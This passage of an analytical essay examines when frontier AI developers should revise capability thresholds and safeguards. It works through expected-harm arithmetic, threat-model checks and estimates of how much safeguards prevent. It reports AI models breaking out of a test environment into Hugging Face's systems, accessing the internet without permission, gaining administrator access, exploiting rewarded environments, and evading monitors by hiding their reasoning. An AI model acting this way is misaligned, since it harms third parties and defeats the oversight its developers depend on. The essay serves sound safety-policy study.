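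The British account gives more detail about what AI contributed. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the centre as saying that none of the exploited weaknesses were new, and that the tools "provide no new capability the typical threat actor would have access to". But the centre also credited the frameworks with "an uplift in capability", because they work faster than people, search exhaustively and cost little to run at scale.

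These statements are compatible, because an attack that uses known methods might still not have happened without AI. Suppose an attack costs $10,000 in skilled labour and brings in $2,000 on average. Criminals who know how to do it will leave it alone. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the attack becomes profitable against thousands of victims without anyone learning anything new, and AI would be responsible for nearly all of those attacks.

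How much this supports lowering a cyber threshold depends on what the threshold covers. OpenAI's Critical level concerns unknown flaws and novel attacks, so many attacks on known weaknesses are no reason to change it.

The autumn attacks are much closer to OpenAI's High level. As Jackson and colleagues quote the definition, a model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", which includes automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". Cost and speed are such bottlenecks. But OpenAI already requires safeguards at High, so the attacks would justify lowering the level only if models below it made them possible and their combined damage could become severe.

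There is some evidence that weaker models are enough. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference that many attackers use older models whose safeguards "are easy to overcome", and that sophisticated software around the model makes up for its age. He described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which an agent with rudimentary instructions found a way in within 90 minutes. If better software keeps making the same models more dangerous, p rises at a fixed level of ability, and a threshold that was right two years ago may now be too high. But nobody has shown where these models fall on OpenAI's scale.

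The evidence on damage is weaker. OpenAI sets a high bar for severe harm, and the British centre thinks ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. The rise is a good reason to check whether the High level should also cover cheap, automated attacks on poorly defended targets. Lowering the High level would require estimates of total losses and of how many attackers would switch to an open model that OpenAI does not control.

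### What OpenAI underestimated

In July 2026, two OpenAI models undergoing cybersecurity tests broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later wrote in *The Defender's Window* that the incident showed "we underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models".

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI said it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which models used tools.

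So OpenAI had misjudged both the ability of its models and the danger of testing them. If it rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models, too low by assessing it as High rather than Critical, the remedy is to reassess the model and improve the tests. The second error is a better reason to tighten the threshold, because it shows that a model can do harm before release, without any malicious user. For models at Sol's level or above, OpenAI now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, so a safeguard is due earlier in a model's life.

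Some of the questions about causation are unusually easy to answer for this incident. No human attacker was directing the models, so the breach would not have happened without them. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports that the researchers had purposely turned off the guardrails, so the incident is rare evidence of what models do without safeguards. In Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI says its retrospective tests suggest that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the breach. That would be evidence for a high e, but the company ran those tests itself and already knew what the safeguards had to catch.

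The capability level is harder to establish. OpenAI has neither released nor named the second model, which carried out most of the breach, so outsiders cannot say how capable a model must be to do the same. Training may also have contributed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded models for exploiting their environment. An equally capable model with different training might have stayed within its limits. Still, Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their own models had hacked real systems during tests, so the problem was not limited to OpenAI.

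### The arithmetic of silence

Developers might also argue that a threshold is too strict because models at a certain level have been in use for years without a catastrophe. Whether this argument works depends on how many years have passed without one and how small a risk developers need to rule out.

If a catastrophe has the same chance p each year, independently of other years, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p, this is about 5% when p × n is about 3. With a yearly risk above 3/n, at least one catastrophe would occur in n years more than 95% of the time, so if none occurs, the upper bound on the yearly risk is about 3/n at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

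To show that the yearly risk is below the 1 in 1,600 of the earlier example, a developer would need 3 × 1,600 = 4,800 years without a catastrophe. Developers have had capability thresholds for little more than three years. If a dozen companies each had three years without a catastrophe, counting them separately would give a total of 36 years. The upper bound would then be 1 in 12 per company per year, still more than a hundred times too high. This calculation also assumes that the companies' records are independent, but their models and safeguards have much in common.

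Safeguards make a quiet record even less informative, because p is the danger without them. If they prevent 80% of catastrophes, only one in five of those that would otherwise occur would appear in the record, so the developer needs 24,000 quiet years instead of 4,800. More effective safeguards would raise that number further. A developer that loosened the threshold because of a quiet record would be removing something that may have kept it quiet.

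Because near misses are more common than catastrophes, a period without near misses can be informative sooner. Suppose one near miss in a hundred would turn into a catastrophe. A catastrophe risk of 1 in 1,600 a year then corresponds to one near miss every 16 years, and it would take 48 years without a near miss to show that the risk is lower. If the figure is one in a thousand, about five years would be enough. Nobody knows the figure, so a developer that wants to loosen its threshold can shorten the wait by assuming that near misses seldom become serious.

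### Incidents that stay out of the record

The rule of three applies only if observers notice and report every event. If they catch only half, it takes twice as many years without a reported event to support the same upper bound on the rate. A catastrophe would be hard to miss, although investigators might not trace it to a model. Near misses are much easier to overlook.

Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face breach a week after it occurred. About two months before the breach, an internal team had seen agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue. OpenAI later conceded that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. A count of publicly known break-outs at the start of July would have missed these events.

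National statistics can lag too. On 3 November, the British centre's chief warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen an increase in exploitation to match the growing number of flaws that AI was uncovering. Three weeks later, the centre dated the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September. The two statements may not refer to quite the same thing, but a developer that cited the lack of a matching increase in early November would have been relying on a record about two months out of date.

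Developers also influence what outsiders learn. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had asked METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July in the Hugging Face incident. That week included many of the key events, but not the warnings in May and June or the events of 19 July, when OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to part of the company's own cloud systems. The public knows about these because OpenAI disclosed them in its own report. The law may not fill such gaps. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the breach.

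Disclosure can also make incidents seem to be increasing faster than they are. Anthropic and Meta reported their incidents after OpenAI did, perhaps because OpenAI's report led them to look harder. Three disclosures in one summer do not show that models had suddenly become more likely to break out.

### Why one incident can outweigh years of quiet

Suppose a developer set its threshold on the belief that the yearly risk of catastrophe at that level is 1 in 1,600, and a critic thinks it is 1 in 16. Three years without a catastrophe are only about 1.2 times as likely if the developer is right as if the critic is, so they should hardly change anyone's mind. At least one catastrophe in those three years would be about 94 times as likely if the critic is right.

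The same holds for near misses, which a developer can learn from before anyone is badly hurt. Suppose the developer expects one near miss a decade, but the true rate is one a year. A year without one favours the developer's estimate by about 2.5 to 1, while a year with two or more favours the higher rate by more than 50 to 1. Incidents can therefore justify tightening a threshold much sooner than their absence can justify loosening it, even for someone who has no preference between the two. When an event is unlikely under both estimates, its absence is weak evidence for either.

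The absence of incidents is good evidence for loosening a threshold when the threat model predicted frequent incidents. Suppose a developer set a threshold expecting unprotected models to cause two near misses a year, and its monitoring would catch half of them. If that prediction were right, the chance of detecting none in three years would be about 5%. Detecting none would be a good reason to think the danger was overstated, provided that the developer had written down the prediction beforehand and tested its monitoring with staged incidents.

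## When does a better threat model justify a change?

Every capability threshold depends on a threat model, an account of how the harm would occur, even if the developer has never published one. Developers often say they have moved a threshold because they now understand the threat better. Outsiders find this reason especially hard to check, because a developer can revise its threat model just by rethinking it, without a new trial or incident.

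### The parts of a threat model

A threat model consists of an actor who attempts harm, the steps they must complete, the bottleneck (the step that stops most people) and the harm that results if they succeed.

Suppose five groups a year try to make and release a pathogen. A quarter of them get the materials, 1% of those produce the agent, and 5% of those release it well enough to cause a catastrophe. Production is the bottleneck. A model that doubles success at production, from 1% to 2%, adds 1 in 8,000 to each group's chance, or 1 in 1,600 a year across all five. That puts it exactly on the line in the earlier example. The developer then discovers that one part of this account was wrong:

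| Part | First belief | Correction | Expected harm from a model on the old line | The line should |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Five groups try each year | Twenty do | Four times as high | Tighten |
| Steps | There are three | There is a fourth, which one group in four completes | A quarter as high | Loosen |
| Bottleneck | Production | Release, which 0.5% manage instead of 5% | A tenth as high | Loosen, for help with production |
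| Harm | $100 billion | $1 trillion | Ten times as high | Tighten |

Each correction could have gone the other way. If only one group tries each year, for example, the line should loosen.

Correcting a mistake about which step is the bottleneck can move two thresholds at once. If release is the hard step, a model that helps only with production matters less than the developer thought. But a model that raises success at release from 0.5% to 5% now adds nine-tenths as much danger as the model at the old threshold. The old threshold doesn't cover it because the developer assumed attackers needed no help with release.

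When Google DeepMind added a lower weapons threshold in April 2026, it kept the same actors as in its critical level and changed only the level of harm, from severe to significant. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a GovAI researcher welcomed the earlier warning but pointed out that the company doesn't explain how it distinguishes significant from severe harm.

### Four checks on a revised threat model

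A revision should name the part of the threat model that was wrong. Outsiders can investigate a specific claim, such as that twenty groups attempt an attack each year, but not a statement that the developer's understanding has evolved. Naming the error also limits how far the threshold can move. If the only error was omitting a step that one group in four completes, the developer can justify tolerating at most four times as much help from the model.

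The developer should also cite something it has learned since it set the threshold. New facts are harder to produce than new arguments, which a company can come up with whenever it has a reason to want a looser threshold. If the developer has learned nothing new, it may simply have decided to tolerate more danger. Correcting a mistake in the original reasoning requires no new facts, but the developer should show what the mistake was.

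A developer that uses a new threat model to loosen one threshold should also use it to tighten others where it supports a stricter rule. For example, if the developer loosens its threshold for help with production because release is the real obstacle, it should tighten its threshold for help with release. Making only the first change would be a selective use of the threat model.

Finally, the developer should say what observation would reverse the change. This gives outsiders something to watch for and makes it harder for the developer to explain away bad news later. The observation must be possible before a catastrophe, such as novices completing a step that the new threat model treats as nearly impossible for them.

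Satisfying these checks publicly could help attackers by revealing exactly which step stops most of them, so a developer may reasonably give the details only to outside reviewers. The checks show whether anyone outside the company has enough information to judge a revision, not whether the revision is correct.

### Autonomous replication becomes a checkpoint

Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, a model would cross the self-replication threshold by completing more than half of a range of software tasks that might lead up to that ability. Each task would take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic demoted the threshold to a checkpoint in October 2024 because, it said, such abilities "would not necessitate the ASL-3 standard".

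There is a good argument for the change. In this threat model, the AI model itself would have to copy its weights out of the company, earn money, rent computers and evade shutdown. The 2023 tasks tested skills near the start of that chain, and a model that copies itself harms few people until the copies do something else. The safeguards also matched the danger poorly. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, notes that the old policy was meant to prevent both escape and theft of models, but that its ASL-3 measures did little about escape.

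Anthropic didn't make this argument in its changelog. It described the original threshold as a stopgap, but didn't say whether the steps had proved harder, the harm smaller or the safeguards unsuitable, and it cited no study or incident. To some extent it also used its reasoning to make the policy stricter, because the same update added a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research, one of the things that might make an autonomous model dangerous.

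Critics thought the changes weakened the policy overall. Stein-Perlman reports that a member of SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management, called the new version weaker and vaguer. Stein-Perlman agreed that it was vaguer and that the new research threshold was much higher, but said the old one had never been precise. A commenter defended the rewrite because it was clearer about which attackers the company must keep out. Stein-Perlman eventually accepted the move away from detailed promises, since nobody yet knows which safeguards will work best.

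Anthropic came closest to passing the fourth check. It aimed to meet, or nearly meet, the ASL-3 security standard by the time a model reached the checkpoint, and it promised to test for further risks. The change therefore replaced a requirement with an aim and set a point for reassessment, but Anthropic didn't say what findings at that point would lead it to restore the threshold.

In April 2025, OpenAI similarly moved autonomous replication to a list of research topics because its threat models were "not yet sufficiently mature". Mowshowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that a new benchmark showed models were already close to replicating autonomously, and that a developer can't protect itself by defending only against attacks it can describe in detail.

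The objection has force against both companies. A threat model may be missing only because nobody has worked out how the harm would happen, so its absence is not evidence that the danger is small. A developer that drops a stopgap threshold should show that the danger is lower than it feared, or keep some protection in place while it finds out. Anthropic partly did the second with its checkpoint.

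### Insiders drop out of a security standard

In May 2025 Anthropic loosened its required safeguards without changing its capability thresholds. The ASL-3 security standard, which guards a model's weights against theft, already did not require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic extended this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state, and called the change "a minor revision".

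It gave more specific reasons than it had for the checkpoint. It argued that the danger at its basic weapons threshold comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a trick that gets round the safeguards for any request) than through theft. It said the few employees who could steal the model did not "significantly affect the risk level". For its threshold on automated research, it argued that the danger generally did not depend on theft.

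The number of potential thieves is a weak argument by itself, because one employee who publishes the weights gives everyone an unguarded model. The company can't take the model back, whereas it can usually fix a jailbreak. The argument depends on how likely a leak is. If twenty employees could steal the model and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of a leak would be about 1 in 500 a year. If the unguarded model had a 1 in 1,600 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the risk of a leak in any one year would add about 1 in 800,000 to the annual chance of catastrophe for as long as the stolen model remained dangerous. On those figures Anthropic is right, especially since strict controls on employees slow down research. If a foreign intelligence service raised the chance of a leak to 1 in 10, the added danger would be fifty times as great.

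The reasoning is sound if leaks are very unlikely, but Anthropic published no estimate of how likely they are. It also cited nothing learned since October 2024, when it wrote the narrower exclusion. The revision added no protection against jailbreaks, which the same reasoning identifies as the more likely route, although the policy already required ASL-3 safeguards to withstand persistent attempts at misuse. Anthropic has also applied this logic to recommend stricter protections. In 2026, it recommended that developers of models capable of automating research guard against malicious insiders, including the chief executive.

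Google DeepMind moved the other way on insiders in April 2026, when it raised the security it recommends for its weapons, cyber and manipulation thresholds to a level that adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, including criminals. The GovAI reviewer called the change especially valuable because people increasingly recognise insiders as a serious risk to AI companies. Google DeepMind didn't estimate the chance of a leak either, so outsiders can't tell whether the two companies disagree about the risk from insiders or about how much protection is worth paying for.

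### A new line for novel weapons

Anthropic gave much less explanation in May 2026 when it reworded its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The purpose, it said, was "to better track the threat model of concern". It didn't say which part of the old threshold had failed to track the threat. The wording in Anthropic's April version can be compared with the current text part by part:

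| Part | April 2026 | Since May 2026 | Effect on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Threat actors, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | Mixed: more money, less expertise |
| Steps | Make or obtain a weapon, and use it | Design and deploy an agent, end to end | Loosens |
| Bottleneck | None named; the model must "significantly help" | Scarce expertise; the model must replace one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists | Loosens |
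| Harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Tightens |
| Baseline | None named | For example, the best AI models of 2023 | Tightens, if the old baseline would have moved forward |

Whether the new threshold is stricter depends on the model. A model that greatly speeds up teams with leading specialists, but can't replace a specialist, could cross only the old threshold. A model that can replace a specialist, but only for weapons about as deadly as COVID-19, crosses only the new one.

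The focus on scarce expertise makes sense if a lack of expertise is what holds attackers back. Suppose 300 leading specialists and 30,000 recent graduates could staff a weapons team, and the same tiny fraction of each group would be willing to. A model that lets every graduate work at a specialist's level is like adding 30,000 specialists, while one that doubles what the specialists can do is like adding 300.

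Anthropic says that expertise is "currently the primary barrier", but the changelog gives no evidence for this. Brent and McKelvey argue that safety assessments overrate tacit knowledge as a barrier, which counts against Anthropic's claim. Anthropic's crop-disease exercises can't show which view is right, because no team worked without the model.

Anthropic has also described the actor in three ways in little more than a year. Its March 2025 version of the threshold concerned "moderately resourced state programs". By April 2026 its example was expert-backed teams, and a month later it was the less specialised team in the table. Each description is defensible, but without reasons for the changes it is hard to know whether they reflect a better understanding of the threat.

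The new wording makes a reversal easier to define. If teams that used a model but had no leading specialist failed because they couldn't get materials or equipment, expertise would not be the main barrier. Anthropic could have named a result like this when it changed the threshold. But the evidence will be hard to collect, because a good comparison needs some of the few hundred specialists the model is supposed to replace.

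### Persuasion leaves one framework and enters another

OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked risks in April 2025, but the other two companies did not do the same. Anthropic had never set a threshold for persuasion because it considered the capability "not yet sufficiently understood", and Google DeepMind added a threshold five months after OpenAI's change.

Under OpenAI's new criteria, a tracked risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible to bring about at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021) and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" without saying which criterion they fail. It added that many of these problems need society-wide solutions, and that it would rely on usage rules and investigations of misuse instead.

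Outsiders had to guess why OpenAI removed persuasion from its safety framework, and their guesses differed. Mowshowitz concluded that persuasion must have failed the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He disputed this because people whom a model has persuaded may not want to undo the damage, so a slow harm can still be irreversible. An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Goldman and Kahn (2025), for *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, defended the removal partly because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release, which is closer to saying that it isn't measurable.

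The two reasons call for different evidence. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind reports nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a comparison group without AI, a model not told to manipulate them, or a model told to manipulate them, then measured changes in what they believed and did. The model was least effective on health topics, and success in one area did not predict success in another.

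If OpenAI dropped persuasion because nobody could measure it, these studies are a reason to reconsider, though not a conclusive one, because laboratory choices about investments or dietary supplements may not predict behaviour in an election. If OpenAI dropped it because society can repair the harm, the studies have little bearing on the decision. OpenAI could have made clear which evidence counts by naming the criterion it used.

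Other critics objected to the direction of the change. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated media, told Goldman and Kahn that removing persuasion was a mistake when models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies downgrading risks just as models approach them. But in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman (2025) thought removing persuasion "seems right", though he is otherwise harsh about the company's safety record. He was less worried about models changing people's views, which OpenAI had focused on, than about manipulation and deception.

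OpenAI also applied its criteria unevenly. Nuclear weapons and autonomous replication also failed the criteria, but OpenAI made them research categories, which it reserves for abilities that could still contribute to severe harm. It didn't do the same for persuasion, and gave no argument that persuasion couldn't contribute to such harm. OpenAI has since brought back harmful manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. There, OpenAI calls its approach exploratory, sets no capability levels and prefers monitoring after release to testing before it. This doesn't show that OpenAI changed its mind about the threat, since the document follows the law's categories of risk.

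In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a manipulation threshold for models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations and so cause severe harm. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the threshold put into practice the company's research on how AI systems manipulate people. A spokesperson also mentioned new tests with human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

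This change does better on the first two checks, because Google DeepMind identified a route to harm that its existing thresholds didn't cover and pointed to research on it. But it published the nine studies six months after it added the threshold, and they show that a model can manipulate people in an experiment without showing how that would lead to severe harm. The company also hasn't said what finding would make it raise or remove the threshold. The GovAI reviewer would like better justification for all of the company's thresholds.

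Google DeepMind agrees with OpenAI that society can defend itself against manipulation. It takes this, and its view that the harm would develop slowly, as reasons not to demand costly security. That inference is better supported than OpenAI's. If other people can limit the damage, a developer's own safeguards may be worth less, but the developer still needs to know when its models have become manipulative enough for those defences to matter.

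## Do stronger safeguards justify raising the line?

A developer may want to loosen a threshold because its safeguards have improved, even if it thinks the ability is as dangerous as before. Better filters can reduce the residual risk, but they don't change p, the yearly chance that the model leads to a catastrophe without safeguards. A claim that the ability is less dangerous than previously thought is a claim about p, so it needs evidence about the ability itself.

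The first version of OpenAI's framework mixed capabilities with safeguards by planning to score each risk both before and after mitigations. According to a forum summary, *OpenAI preparedness framework*, that meant running the capability tests on versions of the model with and without its protections. The 2025 framework dropped this method, which OpenAI now calls "flawed". A model that refuses every question on a weapons test will score close to zero, but the score only shows that it refused those questions as they were asked. An attacker who got past the refusals could still use the ability. OpenAI now runs its capability tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, and assesses the safeguards separately.

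### Safeguards in place and safeguards still to come

The earlier formula can be extended to cover a developer that already has some protections running and is deciding when to add the next tier. Let b be the share of the expected harm that the existing safeguards prevent. The next tier then has only the remainder to work on, and e is the share of that remainder it would prevent. It is due when

(1 − b) × p(c) × H × e > K.

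With the earlier figures (K of $50 million, H of $100 billion and e of 0.8), the next tier is due once the yearly chance of harm reaches 1 in 1,600, assuming no safeguards are in place. If existing safeguards already prevent half the harm, that threshold rises to 1 in 800.

| Share of harm already prevented (b) | Yearly chance, without safeguards, at which the next tier is due |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,600 |
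| 50% | 1 in 800 |
| 80% | 1 in 320 |
| 95% | 1 in 80 |
| 99% | 1 in 16 |

So good safeguards can justify raising the threshold a lot. If each step up in capability doubles the danger, a b of 99% raises the threshold for the next tier by between six and seven steps. Mistakes also do the most harm in the bottom rows. Suppose a developer believes its safeguards prevent 99% of the harm and sets the threshold at 1 in 16, but they really prevent 95%. A model at that threshold then has a 1 in 320 chance of causing a catastrophe, five times what the developer intended.

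This reasoning can only justify raising the threshold for the next tier. A developer that used it to raise the threshold for its existing safeguards could end up removing the protection the argument depends on. For example, a model might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe without classifiers, and half that with them. If the developer raised the threshold for requiring classifiers from 1 in 1,600 to 1 in 800 because they work so well, the model would no longer require them. Switching them off would then return the risk to 1 in 1,000.

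Better safeguards can also justify lowering the threshold. Suppose no safeguards are in place and the next tier would prevent 40% of the harm. That tier is worth adding once the risk reaches 1 in 800. If engineers improve it so that it prevents 80%, it is worth adding at 1 in 1,600, so the threshold should come down. A lower cost has the same effect. If the improved tier costs $25 million a year instead of $50 million, it is worth adding at 1 in 3,200.

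Anthropic's experience with its ASL-3 safeguards can support either raising or lowering a threshold. In its February 2026 announcement, Anthropic said that it had been able to put them in place alone and "at reasonable costs". The safeguards' success is a reason to wait longer before adding more to models that already have them, and to start earlier with less capable models that don't.

In the formula, b is constant, but a safeguard that works on this year's model may work less well on the next one. If the danger doubles with the next model and the safeguards go from preventing half the harm to preventing none, the remaining risk quadruples. A developer that raises a threshold by several steps is relying on its safeguards to work on models it hasn't built yet.

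### Measuring how much a safeguard prevents

The developer has to estimate b, the share of harm prevented, which can be very different from the share of requests refused or attackers stopped. Suppose safeguards stop 99% of attackers, but the 1% who get through are the most skilled and account for 30% of the danger. Then b is 70%, and the next tier is due at 1 in 480, instead of the 1 in 16 that a b of 99% would give.

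Adversarial testing, in which people or other models try to defeat the safeguards, is the most direct evidence. A good test gives the attackers time and lets them learn from failure. One set of tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses attackers that adapt over several turns of conversation, and counts the model as successful only if it withstands every attempt within a given budget. This is a much better guide to b than an average refusal rate. OpenAI also kept some of its attacking models out of Astra's training, so the results don't only measure whether Astra had learned to recognise familiar attacks. It reports that Astra did better than earlier models on both kinds of test. These tests covered only the model's own refusals, without the classifiers and monitoring that surround it in use.

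The number of tests needed depends on how strong a claim the developer wants to make. If about 60 complete attack campaigns all fail, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of such campaigns would succeed. Showing that fewer than 1% would succeed takes about 300 failed campaigns. Testers would have to try as hard as real attackers in each one, so running 300 would be expensive.

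Bug bounties are one way to get that many. Anthropic's program has had hundreds of participants, though many may have tried only briefly. Neither Anthropic's policy nor the February announcement gives the results. The company aims to develop internal testing that finds more weaknesses than all the participants combined, which suggests that outsiders still find some that its own staff miss.

Performance in use also provides evidence about attackers that testers didn't think to imitate. Measures listed in OpenAI's framework include how often monitoring and reports reveal successful attempts, how reliably reviewers catch misuse, and how long it takes to fix a new weakness. The time needed for fixes can set an upper limit on b. If someone finds a new weakness about once a month and the developer takes three days to fix it, attackers who keep up with the latest discoveries can get past the safeguard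 about 10% of the time. Fixing it in one day reduces that to about 3%. An absence of known incidents is much weaker evidence than these measures, since a successful attacker may leave nothing for the developer to notice.

The protection that layered safeguards provide also depends on whether they fail on the same attempts. If refusals stop 90% of attempts and classifiers independently stop 90% of the rest, 1% get through, but if the same attempts defeat both, 10% do. OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers to make their failures less correlated, but only a test of the whole system can show how well that has worked.

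Anthropic's protections against biological misuse have been running since May 2025, longer than most safeguards of their kind. They are good evidence about K, because they show that a company can run classifiers on its products for more than a year without ruinous cost. They are weaker public evidence about b, because Anthropic's current policy gives no figure for how much gets past them. The policy does commit Anthropic to classifiers at least as robust as its first ones and to protections that stay equal or improve. Anthropic expects to keep individuals and small teams from becoming significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, but warns that it can't guarantee this against attackers who continually adapt. This record justifies keeping the protections, but without a figure for how much gets past them, it can't show how far a threshold for the next tier should rise.

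A safety case is meant to bring all this evidence together in one argument. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (GovAI, 2024) gives that argument a set structure and ties it to the setting where the system will operate. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan trace the practice to safety-critical industries and ask how its foundations should change for frontier AI. The structure requires a developer to state which routes to harm each safeguard covers, so that an impressive result on one route doesn't hide a gap in another.

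AI developers are still learning to write safety cases. In a paper of that name, *Safety Cases*, Hilton, Buhl and colleagues argue for them on behalf of Britain's AI Security Institute but list open questions about the methods involved. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls them an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unexpected behaviour.

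### OpenAI's case for releasing Astra

OpenAI found that Astra met its Critical level for cyber ability, and released the model in September 2026 without changing the wording of that level. *Path to Astra* argues instead that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which is a claim about residual risk and is separate from where the threshold should be. Because Astra counted as Critical, OpenAI had to protect it during development as well as at release, including by encrypting the stored model and monitoring all internal work in which it used tools. If OpenAI had raised the threshold because Astra was well protected, some of those protections would no longer have been required.

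OpenAI's argument covers two routes to harm. In one, a malicious user gets Astra to attack hardened systems. Besides the improved refusals, OpenAI applies stricter rules to accounts it considers risky and at first gave only a small group of testers access for advanced cyber work. Limiting access works even if the filters have undiscovered weaknesses, because fewer people can look for them. But OpenAI planned to widen access afterwards, and experience with a small group of testers is weak evidence of how the safeguards will hold with a large one.

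In the other, Astra itself acts without permission. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face breach, in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do this in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra was also flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol.

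But OpenAI also reports that Astra is harder to monitor. Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI notes that these results come mostly from tests in which it told the model to hide, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often overall. Still, monitoring is meant to catch the misbehaviour that training fails to prevent. If a model misbehaves half as often but the monitors miss twice as large a share, just as much misbehaviour goes undetected. And if the flags in the coding simulation depended partly on reading the model's reasoning, a model that reveals less there would receive fewer flags even if it behaved no better.

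Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI rightly added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider the results alongside signs that the model can tell when it is being tested. The tests are good evidence that Astra is safer than Sol would be with the same abilities, but weaker evidence of how much risk remains. "Sufficiently minimize" also has no number that outsiders could compare with an estimate of that risk.

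### When the safeguard weakens or no longer applies

If a developer raises a threshold because its safeguards work, the threshold should stay raised only as long as they do. While existing protections prevent half the harm, the next tier of protections is required when a model's chance of causing a catastrophe without safeguards reaches 1 in 800. The model with a 1 in 1,000 chance is below that threshold. If attackers improve and the existing protections prevent only 20% of the harm, the threshold falls to 1 in 1,280, and the unchanged model is over it.

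OpenAI and Anthropic both have rules for failing safeguards, but neither rule automatically restores the old threshold. OpenAI says it will review whether its safeguards are sufficient if it finds reasonable evidence that they aren't working as expected. Anthropic says it will either keep the protections described in its risk reports or report the changes, generally in a later report. It publishes these reports every three to six months. A firmer rule would set a minimum level of safeguard performance in advance and restore the old threshold as soon as a test showed performance below that level. OpenAI's framework already includes part of this, because it calls for an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard.

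A safeguard also prevents harm only where it is switched on. Constantin reported that OpenAI's monitoring was off for the model that broke into Hugging Face. If monitoring prevents 90% of the harm in the work it covers, but half the potential harm lies in work it doesn't cover, then b, the share of total harm prevented, is 45%.

Stolen or openly released weights are the extreme case, because the developer's classifiers, monitoring and account checks no longer apply. Refusals trained into the model remain, but the developer can't rely on them once someone else can alter the model. For that copy, b is close to zero and the threshold should return to 1 in 1,600. *Safety cases for frontier AI* treats releasing weights and offering access through an online interface as different kinds of deployment, and an argument for one doesn't carry over to the other. OpenAI's framework likewise treats releasing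 weights as a change that can make an existing safeguards report inapplicable.

The risk of theft limits how far better filters can justify raising a threshold, even if the developer never intends to release its weights. Suppose the filters prevent 99% of the harm, but there is a 5% chance that someone steals the model at the start of the year. On average, about 6% of the danger gets through, so the next tier is due at about 1 in 95, instead of the 1 in 16 that would apply without theft. Perfect filters would hardly help, because the 5% from theft would remain. The developer would have to improve its security before it could justify raising the threshold any further, and it may not be able to do so against the strongest attackers. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls security against top-priority operations by the most capable institutions "currently not possible". Restoring the old threshold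 after a theft would protect only later models.

### Fixed thresholds or an overall argument

One way to avoid these problems is to keep the capability threshold fixed and count safeguards only in residual risk. If a model crosses the threshold and the existing protections are good enough, the developer says so and proceeds, as OpenAI did with Astra. Outsiders can then see the judgements about capability and safeguards separately and dispute either one. If a safeguard fails, the developer has to revisit its judgement of residual risk but not the threshold.

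The drawback of writing a threshold together with a list of controls is rigidity. A developer may have to add a costly new tier of controls that would prevent very little harm, because earlier safeguards have already dealt with most of the danger. The list may also be wrong, since the developer has to write it before building the models. Anthropic found it hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away and left its higher levels largely undefined.

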